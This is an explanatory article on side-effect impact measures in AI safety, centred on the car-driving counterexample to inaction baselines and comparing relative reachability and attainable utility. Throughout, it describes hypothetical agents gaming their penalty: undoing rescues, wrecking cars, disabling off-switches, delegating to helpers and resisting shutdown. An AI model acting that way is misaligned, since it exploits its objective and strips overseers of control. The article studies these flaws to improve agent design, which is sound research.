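# The car-driving example against inaction baselines in impact measures

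## How an impact penalty compares acting with doing nothing

The car-driving example is a counterexample from research on impact measures, which are formulas that lower an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings more than its task requires. In the example, an agent is steering a car that will crash if the agent does nothing. If the formula compares the result of each action with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent receives no penalty for lesser harms that the crash would have caused anyway, such as coffee spilled in the car.

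In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) raised the car-driving example as an objection to their own method. They wrote that comparison with inaction was the best choice they had, but "far from ideal". Their reasons for choosing it are easiest to follow in cases simpler than driving a car.

### Side effects and the penalised reward

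A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, as defined by its designers. Suppose they reward a robot for reaching the far side of a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot walks straight through it. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need in order to achieve its objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is not, because the task requires it. Both changes are irreversible, but the agent should be penalized only for breaking the vase.

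Designers could penalize each kind of damage separately, such as breaking vases or scratching furniture, but they would have to think of every kind in advance. An impact measure replaces these separate penalties with a general penalty on disruption. Krakovna described the larger hope as a minimal form of value alignment, because it is hard to specify everything people want and perhaps easier to specify that an agent should leave most things alone. An agent with such a penalty would not turn the Earth into paperclips while doing its task, though it might do the task badly.

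A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, so the usual approach subtracts a penalty from the reward and lets the two compete. At each time step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})

Here s_t is the state of the world at time step t, a_t is the action the agent takes in that state, and r(s_t, a_t) is the ordinary reward for the task. The action leads to the state s_{t+1}, and s'_{t+1} is the baseline state to compare it with. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between these two states as a number. The designers choose the positive constant β to set how much that number counts against the reward.

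Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had already used a formula with the same structure in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their formula was U = u − μR, where u represents the goal, R represents the impact, and μ corresponds to β. They wanted u to have an upper bound and R to have none, so that no amount of success at its task could justify an AI causing enormous disruption.

One of the environments in which Krakovna and colleagues tested impact penalties is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. A box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point for each move. On the quickest route, which takes five moves, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out again. On a seven-move route, it pushes the box to a place from which it can still move it. For the agent to choose the longer route and still reach the goal, the penalty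 has to outweigh the two points saved by the shorter route but not the 50 points for the goal. With the deviation measure they proposed, the agent took the longer route for values of β between 0.05 and 2.

### The three baselines

Designers can choose the formula's baseline and deviation measure separately. The simplest baseline is the starting state, so that s'_{t+1} is always s_0. Earlier methods for safe exploration similarly rewarded the agent for staying able to return to its starting state. This approach is sensible when the agent is the only thing that changes the world.

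Krakovna and colleagues designed a second gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a human, who eats it. The belt advances one square after each of the agent's moves. The agent's task has nothing to do with the sushi, but once the sushi is gone, the penalty rises no matter who removed it, because the world differs from the starting state. The agent can avoid this by pushing the dish off the belt before it reaches the human. This is called interference, because the agent prevents an event it did not cause, only to keep its penalty low.

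A better standard of comparison would include everything that was going to happen anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed the world in which the AI never turned on. To keep that world possible, they imagined sending the start-up signal through a wire in an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the signal would be interrupted. The AI would have to keep the world in which the signal arrives close to the world in which it does not, as judged by a very large number of varied measurements, from the air pressure in Dhaka to closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange.

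In a gridworld, the agent has an action called the noop, which does nothing for one time step. The initial inaction baseline s'_{t+1} is the state the world would have reached from s_0 if the agent had taken only noops. The 2019 papers call it just the "inaction baseline". It removes the agent's incentive to interfere on the sushi belt, because the human eats the sushi in the comparison world too.

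Comparing with inaction creates a new problem when the agent's task is to stop something that would otherwise happen. Suppose the sushi is replaced with a vase that will fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline, the agent does nothing and the vase breaks, so a successful rescue makes the actual world differ from the baseline for the rest of the episode. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks. This is called offsetting, because the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions to bring the world back towards the baseline.

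The trouble arises because the comparison world splits off at the start and never takes account of anything the agent has done since. Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, worked on a remedy in a 2018 post, *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*. Clinginess was Turner's word for an agent's tendency to keep the world from changing. For every step of a plan, the post describes two simulations, one in which the agent carries out the plan through that step and then stops, and one in which it stops just before that step. Any effect that appears only in the first simulation is due to that step, and it is penalized exactly once if it also turns up in the final outcome. An agent that knocks a vase off a table and catches it in time therefore incurs no penalty.

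The simpler version that entered the later literature is the stepwise inaction baseline. Its s'_{t+1} is the state the world would have reached from s_t, the actual current state, if the agent had chosen the noop instead of a_t, so the comparison restarts at each step. On the vase belt, the agent is penalized at most for the rescue, because a noop at that moment would have left the vase on the belt. One step later the vase is on the floor and a noop would leave it there, so putting it back on the belt would depart from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline in the 2019 version of their paper and credited it to *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

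### Two ways to measure the deviation

How strongly a bad baseline influences an agent depends on what d measures. A distance between the two states, such as one based on the positions of the agent and the vase, treats a moved vase much like a shattered one. The two measures that dominated research in 2019 instead compare what the agent could still do from each state.

Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, asks how much harder it has become to reach other states:

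d_RR(s_t; s'_t) = (1/n) Σ_x max(R(s'_t; x) − R(s_t; x), 0)

The sum runs over all n states x of the environment, and R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the undiscounted version, if the environment is deterministic, R is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. The discounted version also accounts for time. If the shortest path from s to x takes N steps, R(s; x) = γ^N, where γ is slightly below 1. The agent's current state has reachability 1, more distant states have less, and unreachable states have 0.

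The paper considers a world with two vases that nobody can mend, which has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If both would be whole in the baseline and the agent has broken the first, two of the four states are unreachable and the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. If the agent then breaks the second vase, a third state becomes unreachable and the penalty rises to 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, would already be at its maximum after the first vase, so it would give the agent no reason to spare the second. With discounting, the penalty for the first vase is (1 + γ)/4, or 0.475 when γ is 0.9. This is slightly less than 2/4 because the state with only the second vase broken was one step away from the baseline state.

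Attainable utility, the measure of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its real one, and the penalty depends on how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue them:

d_AU(s_t; s'_t) = (1/m) Σ_i |V_i(s'_t) − V_i(s_t)|

V_i(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect from state s if it pursued only the i-th of the m auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues wrote the penalty in terms of actions, as the sum over all goals of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, noop)|, where Q_i(s, a) is what the agent could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s. The definition therefore includes the stepwise comparison with the noop. Reaching a particular state is one kind of goal, so relative reachability is a special case. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and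 colleagues drew theirs at random, and the agent still behaved cautiously.

The two formulas also differ in how they treat gains. The first contains max(…, 0), which counts only losses; this is the truncated form. The second contains an absolute value, so it penalizes an agent for becoming more capable as well as less capable. Either measure can take either form. In the two-vase world, suppose that the second vase would be broken in the baseline and that the agent has broken the first one instead. The agent has lost access to one state and gained access to another, so truncated relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4 and the absolute version gives 1/2.

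Turner and colleagues counted gains in ability as well as losses because they took both to be signs of a high-impact action. A cleaning robot that topples a table makes it harder to lay the table, and one that accidentally switches on a stove makes it easier to cook an omelette. A more serious case is an agent that disables its own off-switch, since it loses no abilities by doing so and preserves a great many. However, the absolute form also discourages an agent from bringing about changes that people would welcome.

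### What the gridworld tests found

Krakovna and colleagues at first attributed offsetting to the deviation measure, not the baseline. In the June 2018 version of their paper, they compared relative reachability with a distance between positions, using the initial inaction baseline for both. With the distance measure, the agent rescued the vase, collected its 50 points and put the vase back on the belt. With relative reachability, it left the vase where it was safe. They concluded that the distance measure failed because it is symmetric, so it penalizes preventing an irreversible event as much as causing one. A measure based on reachability can distinguish the two.

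That conclusion depended on the undiscounted version of their measure. After a rescue, the agent can still break the vase at any time, so the states with a broken vase remain reachable, the penalty is zero, and there is nothing to offset. They noted that discounting might bring offsetting back if γ was low and the episodes were long.

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent would need four steps to return the vase to the belt and have it fall. A state with the broken vase then has a reachability of about 0.66 from the actual world, compared with 1 from a baseline world already in that state. This loss of reachability is modest, but the agent incurs it again at every remaining step and can stop it by putting the vase back.

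For the 2019 version, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates it as it learns. They ran 20 random seeds and scaled performance from 0 to 1. On the vase belt, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the initial inaction baseline and performed well with the stepwise one. On the sushi belt, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting state baseline, and neither interfered with the meal under the other two baselines. Krakovna and colleagues now attributed offsetting to the baseline.

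*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post that summarises this work and that of Turner and colleagues, describes the deviation measure as "a filter for the properties of the baseline". A bad baseline creates the incentive, and some measures happen not to register it. On the vase belt, for example, undiscounted relative reachability with initial inaction passes in its truncated form but fails in its absolute form, because a rescued vase gives the agent options that the baseline world lacks, and only the absolute form counts these. The deviation measure can also make a baseline look better than it is. On the sushi belt, the simple measure that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state caused no interference, even with the starting state as baseline. The agent can never restore the starting arrangement there, so the penalty stayed at its maximum throughout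 and gave the agent no reason to touch the sushi. The post calls this the right behaviour "arguably, for the wrong reason".

Turner and colleagues ran a separate ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time to see what each part contributes. Their five gridworlds tested whether the agent would push a box into a corner, bump into a human, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or stop a pallet unrelated to its task. Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences passed all five tests. With initial inaction as the baseline, it failed only the vase test. With the starting state as the baseline, it stopped the pallet and disabled the off-switch. Discounted relative reachability, which they ran in its truncated form with initial inaction, failed the vase and off-switch tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass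 all five with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences, which would mean that these two choices mattered more than the choice between states and goals.

The two groups wrote their code independently, and their results agreed except for the starting state baseline on the off-switch test, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is also narrow because researchers built each of these boards to bring out one known fault, and the agents acted in a small world where a simulator could supply the consequences of doing nothing. A failure is still informative, since an agent that puts the vase back on a toy belt has an incentive that will not vanish in a larger world, but a pass shows only that the baseline avoids already known faults.

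### Why stepwise inaction looked best in 2019

By that standard, the stepwise baseline was the best of the three. The starting-state baseline failed on the sushi belt and initial inaction failed on the vase belt, while stepwise inaction handled both. Under initial inaction, the agent left the rescued vase alone only if relative reachability was undiscounted and truncated. An undiscounted measure does not penalize damage that the agent could repair with enough time, and a truncated one lets the agent disable its off-switch. The stepwise baseline let designers use discounting and absolute differences instead, without bringing back offsetting.

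Krakovna's (2019) slides for a talk, *Measuring side effects*, listed a bad incentive for each of the older baselines but none for the stepwise one. The only drawback they listed for the stepwise baseline was the need to model the future effects of each action. Two years later, Krakovna told AXRP that stepwise inaction had seemed clearly better at the time because it avoided offsetting, a judgement she had since revised. The slides already included a different doubt. In both conveyor belt examples, doing nothing is harmless once the agent has done its work, but one of the open questions at the end of the talk was whether the stepwise baseline could handle cases where the default outcome is bad, as it is for an agent driving a car on a winding road.

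## What goes wrong when doing nothing means a crash

The car example is older than the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues included the crash and the spilled coffee in the June 2018 version of their paper, in a list of problems for future work. The 2019 version repeats the example in its conclusions, but the car is now on a winding road, where a noop at any point leads to a crash.

In 2018, inaction meant doing nothing since the start of the episode, and a moving car left unsteered for that long will have crashed on almost any road. The newer stepwise baseline replaces only the latest action with a noop. A car can survive a moment without steering on a straight road, so the comparison world would still contain an intact car. The winding road makes the example apply to the stepwise baseline too, because doing nothing is never harmless on a road that keeps bending.

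Later authors found the same problem beyond winding roads. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put the car on a highway and treated it as an example of continuous control, where the agent has to keep acting. They called the design of safe baselines for such tasks an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties there. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, described a self-driving car about to enter a curve, and extended the point to any task that takes a sequence of actions and does harm if suddenly interrupted. A robot that stops halfway through a surgical operation would be another case. *Standing Still Is Not an Option* (2023) similarly criticizes existing forms of attainable utility for suiting only tasks where doing nothing for one time step is a valuable option.

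The stepwise baseline is still used. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it, partly because an agent that does nothing then never incurs a penalty. Turner and colleagues named the same advantage in 2019. This works well for a robot in a room with a vase, but it also means that a driver who crashes by doing nothing incurs no penalty. The task reward may still deter the crash, since a wrecked car cannot reach its destination, but it does not protect the coffee.

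### The spilled coffee in numbers

Krakovna and colleagues gave no figures for the car, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the deviation measure covers two goals of equal weight, a working car and a full cup of coffee. Each is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it cannot. The car is in a bend, and the agent has three options. The noop loses both the car and the coffee, careful steering keeps both, and rough steering keeps the car but spills the coffee. The stepwise baseline is the outcome of the noop, where both goals are worth 0, so the penalty for each option is its average difference from 0 across the two goals.

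| Action | Working car | Full cup | Truncated penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful steering | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Steering and spilling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

None of the three options leaves the agent worse off than a crash would, so the truncated penalty is 0 for all of them, which is the fault in the original example. The penalty misses only damage that the crash would also have caused. It would still count a letter box that the agent knocked down and the crash would have spared, but the agent can break anything inside the car without penalty.

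With the absolute form, the penalty is twice as large for the careful driver as for the careless one, when it should be smaller. Compared with a wreck, the careful driver has gained a car and a cup of coffee, which both count toward the penalty, while the careless driver has gained only a car.

Raising the penalty weight β makes this worse. Let r be the reward for keeping the car on the road for one time step, and suppose that a crash earns nothing. Careful steering then yields r − β, spilling yields r − β/2, and crashing yields 0. Spilling beats careful steering for every positive β, and the gap grows with β. Crashing beats careful steering once β exceeds r, and beats spilling too once β exceeds 2r. Designers who responded to spilled coffee by increasing the penalty would therefore strengthen the car's incentive to spill it, and eventually cause a crash.

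At each time step, the stepwise baseline penalizes a driving agent again for not crashing, as Alexander Turner has acknowledged. On a winding road that takes 1,000 steps, the careful driver in the table accumulates a penalty of 1,000 before weighting. An agent that spills its coffee at the first bend receives a penalty of 1/2 there and, because it has no coffee left to save, 1/2 at every later step, for a total of 500. The truncated form would remove this incentive to spill the coffee, but it lets an agent disable its off-switch.

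### Dividing by almost nothing

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues also scaled the penalty, which produces a more extreme result in the car. They had a good reason for scaling. If designers double every auxiliary reward, the best way to pursue each goal stays the same, but the penalty doubles. To cancel this effect, Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the total value that the agent could still attain after a noop:

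R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, noop)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, noop)

R is the task reward, and λ has the same role as β. The scaling gave λ a clear meaning in the gridworlds. When the agent reached its goal, the episode ended and every auxiliary value fell to zero, so the numerator equalled the denominator. This reduced the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 1 − λ, and for λ above 1 the agent never finished its task that way.

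If the auxiliary values cannot be negative, losses alone cannot push the fraction above 1. Gains have no such limit, and in the car every change from doing nothing counts as a gain. With the values in the table, the denominator is 0, so the fraction is undefined. Suppose instead that the car and coffee each have a small chance of surviving, and replace every 0 in the two goal columns with 0.01. For careful steering, the numerator is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 and the denominator is 0.02, so the fraction is 99. For steering and spilling, it is 0.99/0.02 = 49.5. At λ = 0.67, the default in the gridworlds, the careful driver would lose about 66 points per step, whereas completing the task earned 1 point.

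The same formula penalizes destruction far less. If a noop would have kept the car and the coffee safe and the agent wrecked both, the fraction would be 1.98/2 = 0.99, so the agent is penalized 100 times as much for saving them from a crash as for causing one.

Turner and colleagues also allowed designers to divide by the penalty for some mild action, but a suitable one is hard to find on a winding road. Switching on the radio leads to the same crash as a noop, so its penalty is again close to zero. Careful steering has a large enough penalty to divide by, but using it only restores the figures of 1 and 1/2 from the table, as does leaving out the scaling. Scaling exaggerates the fault, which comes from using a crash as the baseline.

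### Simulating what happens next

The table treats the crash as immediate, whereas many harms take several time steps to appear. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is in the air and still whole. In the stepwise baseline, the agent is still holding the vase, which is also whole, so comparing the two shows no damage. When the vase hits the ground some steps later, it breaks whether or not the agent acts at that step. The baseline therefore also contains a broken vase, and a simple stepwise penalty never penalizes the damage.

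The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state onwards. Designers compare a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. In the first, the vase falls and breaks, and in the second, it stays in the agent's hands. These futures differ as soon as the agent lets go, so the agent is penalized at that moment.

Attainable utility also needs rollouts because its comparison with a noop covers only one step, after which the agent is free to act again. Turner and colleagues considered an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. After one noop it still has time to disable the switch, so disabling it immediately looks barely different from waiting. If the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is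 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would make the penalty 250. In the gridworld test, the version of their agent without rollouts disabled the switch unless λ was so high that it gave up on the task.

A designer who wants to catch dropped vases and disabled off-switches therefore has reason to use rollouts in the car as well. In the 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues replaced each value V_i with a rollout value, which averages it over the simulated future:

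RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k V_i(s^(k))

Here s^(k) is the state the agent would reach from s after k noops, so s^(0) is s itself. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the agent has just steered carefully through a bend. At k = 0 the car and the coffee are intact. The simulated agent then does nothing, so it leaves the road at the next bend, and both goals have value 0 from k = 1. With γ = 0.99, the rollout value of each goal is 0.01. After a noop it is 0, since the car has crashed. The absolute penalty falls from 1 to 0.01 for careful steering, and from 1/2 to 0.005 for steering and spilling. The agent is still penalized less if it spills the coffee. The truncated penalties remain 0.

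In their own experiments, Turner and colleagues compared only the end points of the rollouts, after noops up to time step 9. If both simulated cars have crashed by then, there is no difference to measure, and the penalty for every option is 0 before scaling. The penalty therefore doesn't protect the coffee, which is destroyed in the simulation whatever the agent does.

How badly the rollouts fail depends on how soon inaction becomes fatal. Suppose that each time step is a small fraction of a second. After a noop, the car passes through 20 successive states from which the agent could still save it, and after careful steering, 21. Attainable utility without rollouts would now work well. One noop leaves both goals within reach, so careful steering gets no penalty and a spill gets a penalty of 1/2. With the averaged rollouts, the absolute penalty is about 0.008 for careful steering and 0.095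 for a spill. The spill still gets the larger penalty, but only a fifth of what it should be. If the designers compare only the end points of the rollouts, and these come after the crash, the spill again gets no penalty.

Short time steps thus make the car example much less damaging to the stepwise baseline without rollouts. But leaving out the rollouts is still unsafe, because the agent could then disable its off-switch with almost no penalty.

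Lindner and colleagues traced the problem to the assumption that the simulated agent never acts again. For example, an agent may be able to jump, but in the rollout it cannot plan its landing, so the penalty for the jump reflects a fall that the real agent would have avoided. The mathematics does not require this assumption, because *(In)action rollouts* defines the rollout value for any policy, not only for the policy of always choosing the noop.

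Turner has also blamed the penalty for not crashing on an unsuitable rollout policy rather than on the stepwise comparison itself. This is right if the car can survive one noop, because a simulated agent that then resumed steering would save the car in both futures, and they would differ only in the spill. But if a single noop causes a crash, as in the 2019 wording of the example, steering afterwards cannot save the baseline car. The actual car would stay on the road in its rollout while the baseline car would already have crashed, and the absolute penalties would again be 1 and 1/2.

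### A parked car and a moving one

The initial inaction baseline avoids all of these problems if the episode starts with the car parked. It compares the driver with one who never set out, instead of one who stops steering on the road, as the stepwise baseline does. An agent that has done nothing since the start is still in the garage with a working car and a full cup, so both goals are worth 1 in the comparison world. The penalty is therefore 0 for careful steering, 1/2 for a spill and 1 for a crash, in both the truncated and the absolute form.

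Lindner and colleagues pointed out that this depends on where the episode begins. If it begins when the agent takes over a moving car from a human, an agent that did nothing would soon crash. The comparison world then contains a wreck, and the penalties in the table apply again. The 2018 wording of the example concerned this baseline, and it makes sense only if the episode begins with the car already moving.

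After a takeover, initial inaction can be a worse baseline than stepwise inaction. Once the agent has parked at its destination, a noop does no harm, so the stepwise penalty stops. Under initial inaction, the comparison world contains the wreck for the rest of the episode, so the absolute form keeps penalizing the agent for the intact car and the full cup. The agent can end this penalty by wrecking the car after it has collected its reward. This is the same offsetting as putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

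Researchers disagree about whether a baseline should rule out such cases. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, under which the system harms neither itself nor its surroundings. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) held that it should represent what happens by default, even if the outcome is bad. They argued that the agent does not cause the bad outcomes of the default, so these are not its side effects. That reasoning fits the sushi belt, where the human would eat the sushi with or without the agent, but it fits the takeover poorly, because the human was steering until the agent took the wheel.

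In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a baseline in which the AI never turned on. This baseline would handle the takeover correctly, because the human would still be driving and the coffee would still be in the cup. Lindner and colleagues noted that later work had replaced it with a slightly different baseline, in which the agent is present but inactive, and that an agent's mere presence can affect its environment. In the car example, nobody else is steering because the agent is there.

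## Why changing the baseline trades one fault for another

If the stepwise baseline fails in a car, the obvious repair is to return to the initial inaction baseline, which compares the driver with one who never left the garage. This ends the repeated penalties for steering. The agent would benefit so much that it might make this change itself, as a comment under the post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* implies. Before setting off, it could build a helper that does all the driving while the agent takes only noops. The stepwise penalty would then be zero at every bend, because the agent's own action is always the noop. Rollouts can still capture the helper's effects, but only once, when the agent builds it. From then on, the agent is in effect under an initial inaction baseline.

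But the repair brings back offsetting, as in the earlier example of taking over a moving car. If 100 time steps remain after the agent has parked and collected its reward, its total penalty for the intact car and the full cup is 100 under the absolute form, before weighting. The agent can halve this penalty by pouring away the coffee, or remove nearly all of it by driving into a wall.

If the truncated form covers only the car and the cup, it gives the agent no reason to hit the wall, since the agent has lost neither. Discounted relative reachability still gives the agent a small reason, because states with a wrecked car take a few more steps to reach from a parked car than from a wreck. A small reason also remained on the vase belt in the 2019 tests by Krakovna and colleagues.

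Starting the episode in the garage protects the coffee but doesn't rule out offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a single reward for driving a passenger to the station. In the comparison world the passenger is still at home, so the agent can collect the reward and then lower its penalty by driving the passenger back.

### A red light on a straight road

Stepwise inaction prevents this by removing the incentive for every kind of offsetting. In July 2020, Krakovna, posting as Vika, argued that this is also a fault, because some offsetting is necessary. The example is again a car, but on a straight road, with a reward for reaching point B. The car is at rest in state s0. The agent accelerates to reach s1, and the car then keeps its speed without further action. It is approaching a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road. If the agent takes a noop in s1, the car runs the light and hits the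 pedestrian (s2), then continues to s3. To avoid the collision, the agent has to brake (s4) and then accelerate again (s5).

Suppose the deviation measure compares only the pedestrian's state, which is 1 if unharmed and 0 if harmed, and the stepwise baseline uses rollouts that extend past the crossing. The penalties before weighting are as follows.

| Action | Stepwise, truncated | Stepwise, absolute | Initial inaction |
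|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating from rest (s0 to s1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running the light (s1 to s2) | 0 | 0 | 1, and again at each later step |
| Braking (s1 to s4) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accelerating once the road is clear (s4 to s5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the collision when it first accelerates, because a simulated car that never brakes will hit the pedestrian. Braking later does not reduce this penalty. In s1 the collision has become the default outcome, so running the light adds no further penalty, and in the absolute form stopping doubles the total penalty.

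No choice of penalty weight β corrects this. If reaching point B earns r, an agent that runs the light ends up with r − β. An agent that stops ends up with at most r − β under the truncated form, minus any loss from the delay, and r − 2β under the absolute form. If β is below r, the agent has a reason to drive but none to stop, and if β is above r, it never sets off. The initial inaction baseline gives the right incentive because it compares every state with one where the car is parked and the pedestrian is unharmed.

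The noop fails to steer on the winding road, so each bend brings a new crash for the agent to prevent. On the straight road, it keeps the car running smoothly and is dangerous only because the agent has already accelerated and somebody is in the way. A default policy that followed the road would save the coffee on the winding road, but on the straight road it would still drive through the red light unless it also obeyed traffic signals.

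Stuart Armstrong replied that the example showed the penalty needs more information about what effects mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna disagreed, arguing that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should give more weight to the pedestrian's death.

### The door left open

A second example comes from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper on future tasks. An agent has to go to the store and must open the door to leave the house. Once it is outside, the door is open and a vase in the house is still intact. If the agent does nothing about the door, the wind knocks the vase over and breaks it. If the agent closes the door, the vase stays intact.

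As at the red light, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout from that moment includes the wind. Closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty. With an initial inaction baseline, the door is closed and the vase is intact in the comparison world, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline policy from the start of the episode, which reverses the preference in the 2019 paper.

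Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both offset an effect of the agent's earlier actions. The agent should close the door, because the open door was only a means of getting to the store, but it should leave the vase alone, because an intact vase was the purpose of the rescue. Initial inaction rewards the agent for undoing both effects, and stepwise inaction rewards it for undoing neither. Both formulas use only the state of the world and a simulated alternative, and neither includes whether an effect is a means or a purpose.

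### Relying on the task reward

Krakovna proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline and putting the missing information into the task reward. If the agent in the vase belt example earned 1 point for every time step in which the vase was intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue, putting the vase back would reduce its total reward. Krakovna and colleagues thought it was fair to ask this of designers because, although nobody can list everything an agent should avoid, the effects that make up the task are part of what it should do.

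Krakovna told AXRP that the original reward had another weakness. In the first version of the vase belt, the agent kept pushing the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward each time. Krakovna stopped this by arranging the board so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back, and later described the fix as a hack.

In the takeover case, a state-based reward would give the agent r for every step in which the car is undamaged at its destination. Under the absolute form, leaving everything alone then yields r − β per step and wrecking the car yields 0, so the agent spares the car if r is greater than β. But the reward protects only the effects that the designers thought to include. Pouring away the coffee yields r − β/2, so the agent still has no reason to spare it.

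Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to this approach. First, a state in which the task is complete can still have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept those side effects. Second, many tasks, such as keeping a car in its lane, have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward gradually. Third, an agent that goes on earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. This is a problem for designers who chose the truncated form to avoid penalizing rescues, since that form already lets an agent disable its off-switch.

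### Restarting the baseline at each reward

For cases where designers cannot write such a reward, Krakovna suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The comparison world then starts from the rewarded state and continues with noops. After the agent is rewarded for saving the vase, the vase is off the belt in the comparison world too, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The agent gets no reward for the walk to the store until it arrives, so the door stays closed in the comparison world until then, and the agent still has a reason to close the real one. To catch delayed effects, designers also need rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode.

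Restarting the baseline at each reward also removes the reason to wreck the car after a takeover, because the comparison world restarts with a parked car once the agent has arrived. But until then, the comparison world still contains a wreck, and the coffee is no safer than before. The proposal also assumes that rewards are rare and that designers add no intermediate rewards to guide learning. If a driving agent gets a reward at every step for staying on the road, the baseline restarts at every step and is the same as the stepwise baseline.

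Any version of the initial inaction baseline also has a practical disadvantage, because it depends on how many steps have passed since the start. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, which fits how standard reinforcement learning methods define rewards. Krakovna proposed two ways to address this. One is to simulate the future in which the agent does nothing and draw one comparison state from it at random, which requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. The other is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing that future with a simulation of the agent's whole policy, which requires a model of everything the agent might do.

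By 2021 Krakovna no longer favoured the stepwise baseline and wanted something closer to initial inaction, with another way to prevent bad offsetting. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, questioned whether the task reward could prevent it. If an AI invents a cure for cancer, the point is that people live longer and do things with their lives, and no designer could write all of that into a reward. Initial inaction would also count those effects as deviations, since without the AI those people would have died. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and suggested adding information about human preferences or restarting the baseline when the task is complete, but called this "a bit hacky". Krakovna said of the choice of baseline, "I don't have a good answer for what is the right choice". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the usual baseline in side-effects research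 as one where the agent takes no action.

### Other ways to separate means from purposes

Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field needed a new baseline, and sketched one based on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. When the task is to reach a goal state, the baseline would keep the agent from interfering with the effects of that state, which are its children in the graph, and allow the agent to offset anything else. The vase stays whole because it is off the belt, so the agent must not break it. Arriving at the store does not cause the door to be open, so the agent may close it.

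The sketch works less well for Filan's test case of a nuclear power plant, which Krakovna discussed on AXRP. The plant produces pollution, which the agent should clean up. But if the goal state is a running plant, pollution and electricity are both its children in the causal graph, so the rule would protect both. Krakovna said in the interview that the good effects of achieving a goal are hard to separate from its side effects. Lindner and colleagues limited the proposal to tasks with a goal state and an available causal graph, and left other tasks open.

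Naiff and Goel considered a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited number of steps and compares its outcome with doing nothing for the same period. The agent could open a door and close it, or accelerate and brake, without being penalized for harm that its own plan prevents. Offsetting within this period might still be unwanted, but they expected it to do less harm than reversing something done long ago, which other people may already have relied on in their decisions. The agent would still miss harm that appears after the period ends. The compromise also would not help on the winding road, where doing nothing for the length of the plan still leads to a crash.

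adamShimi, a reader of Krakovna's 2020 post, suggested comparing both outcomes, braking and hitting the pedestrian, with the present moment, since a death is a larger change from the present than a stop. Alexander Turner liked the idea but thought it would give agents strong incentives to avoid shutdown. An agent that is on now and able to stay on would incur a large penalty for letting anyone turn it off.

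### Agents that restrict themselves

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Stuart Armstrong found that changing the baseline does not remove time inconsistency. He called an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit what it can choose later. Other agents could exploit this by charging it for the restriction.

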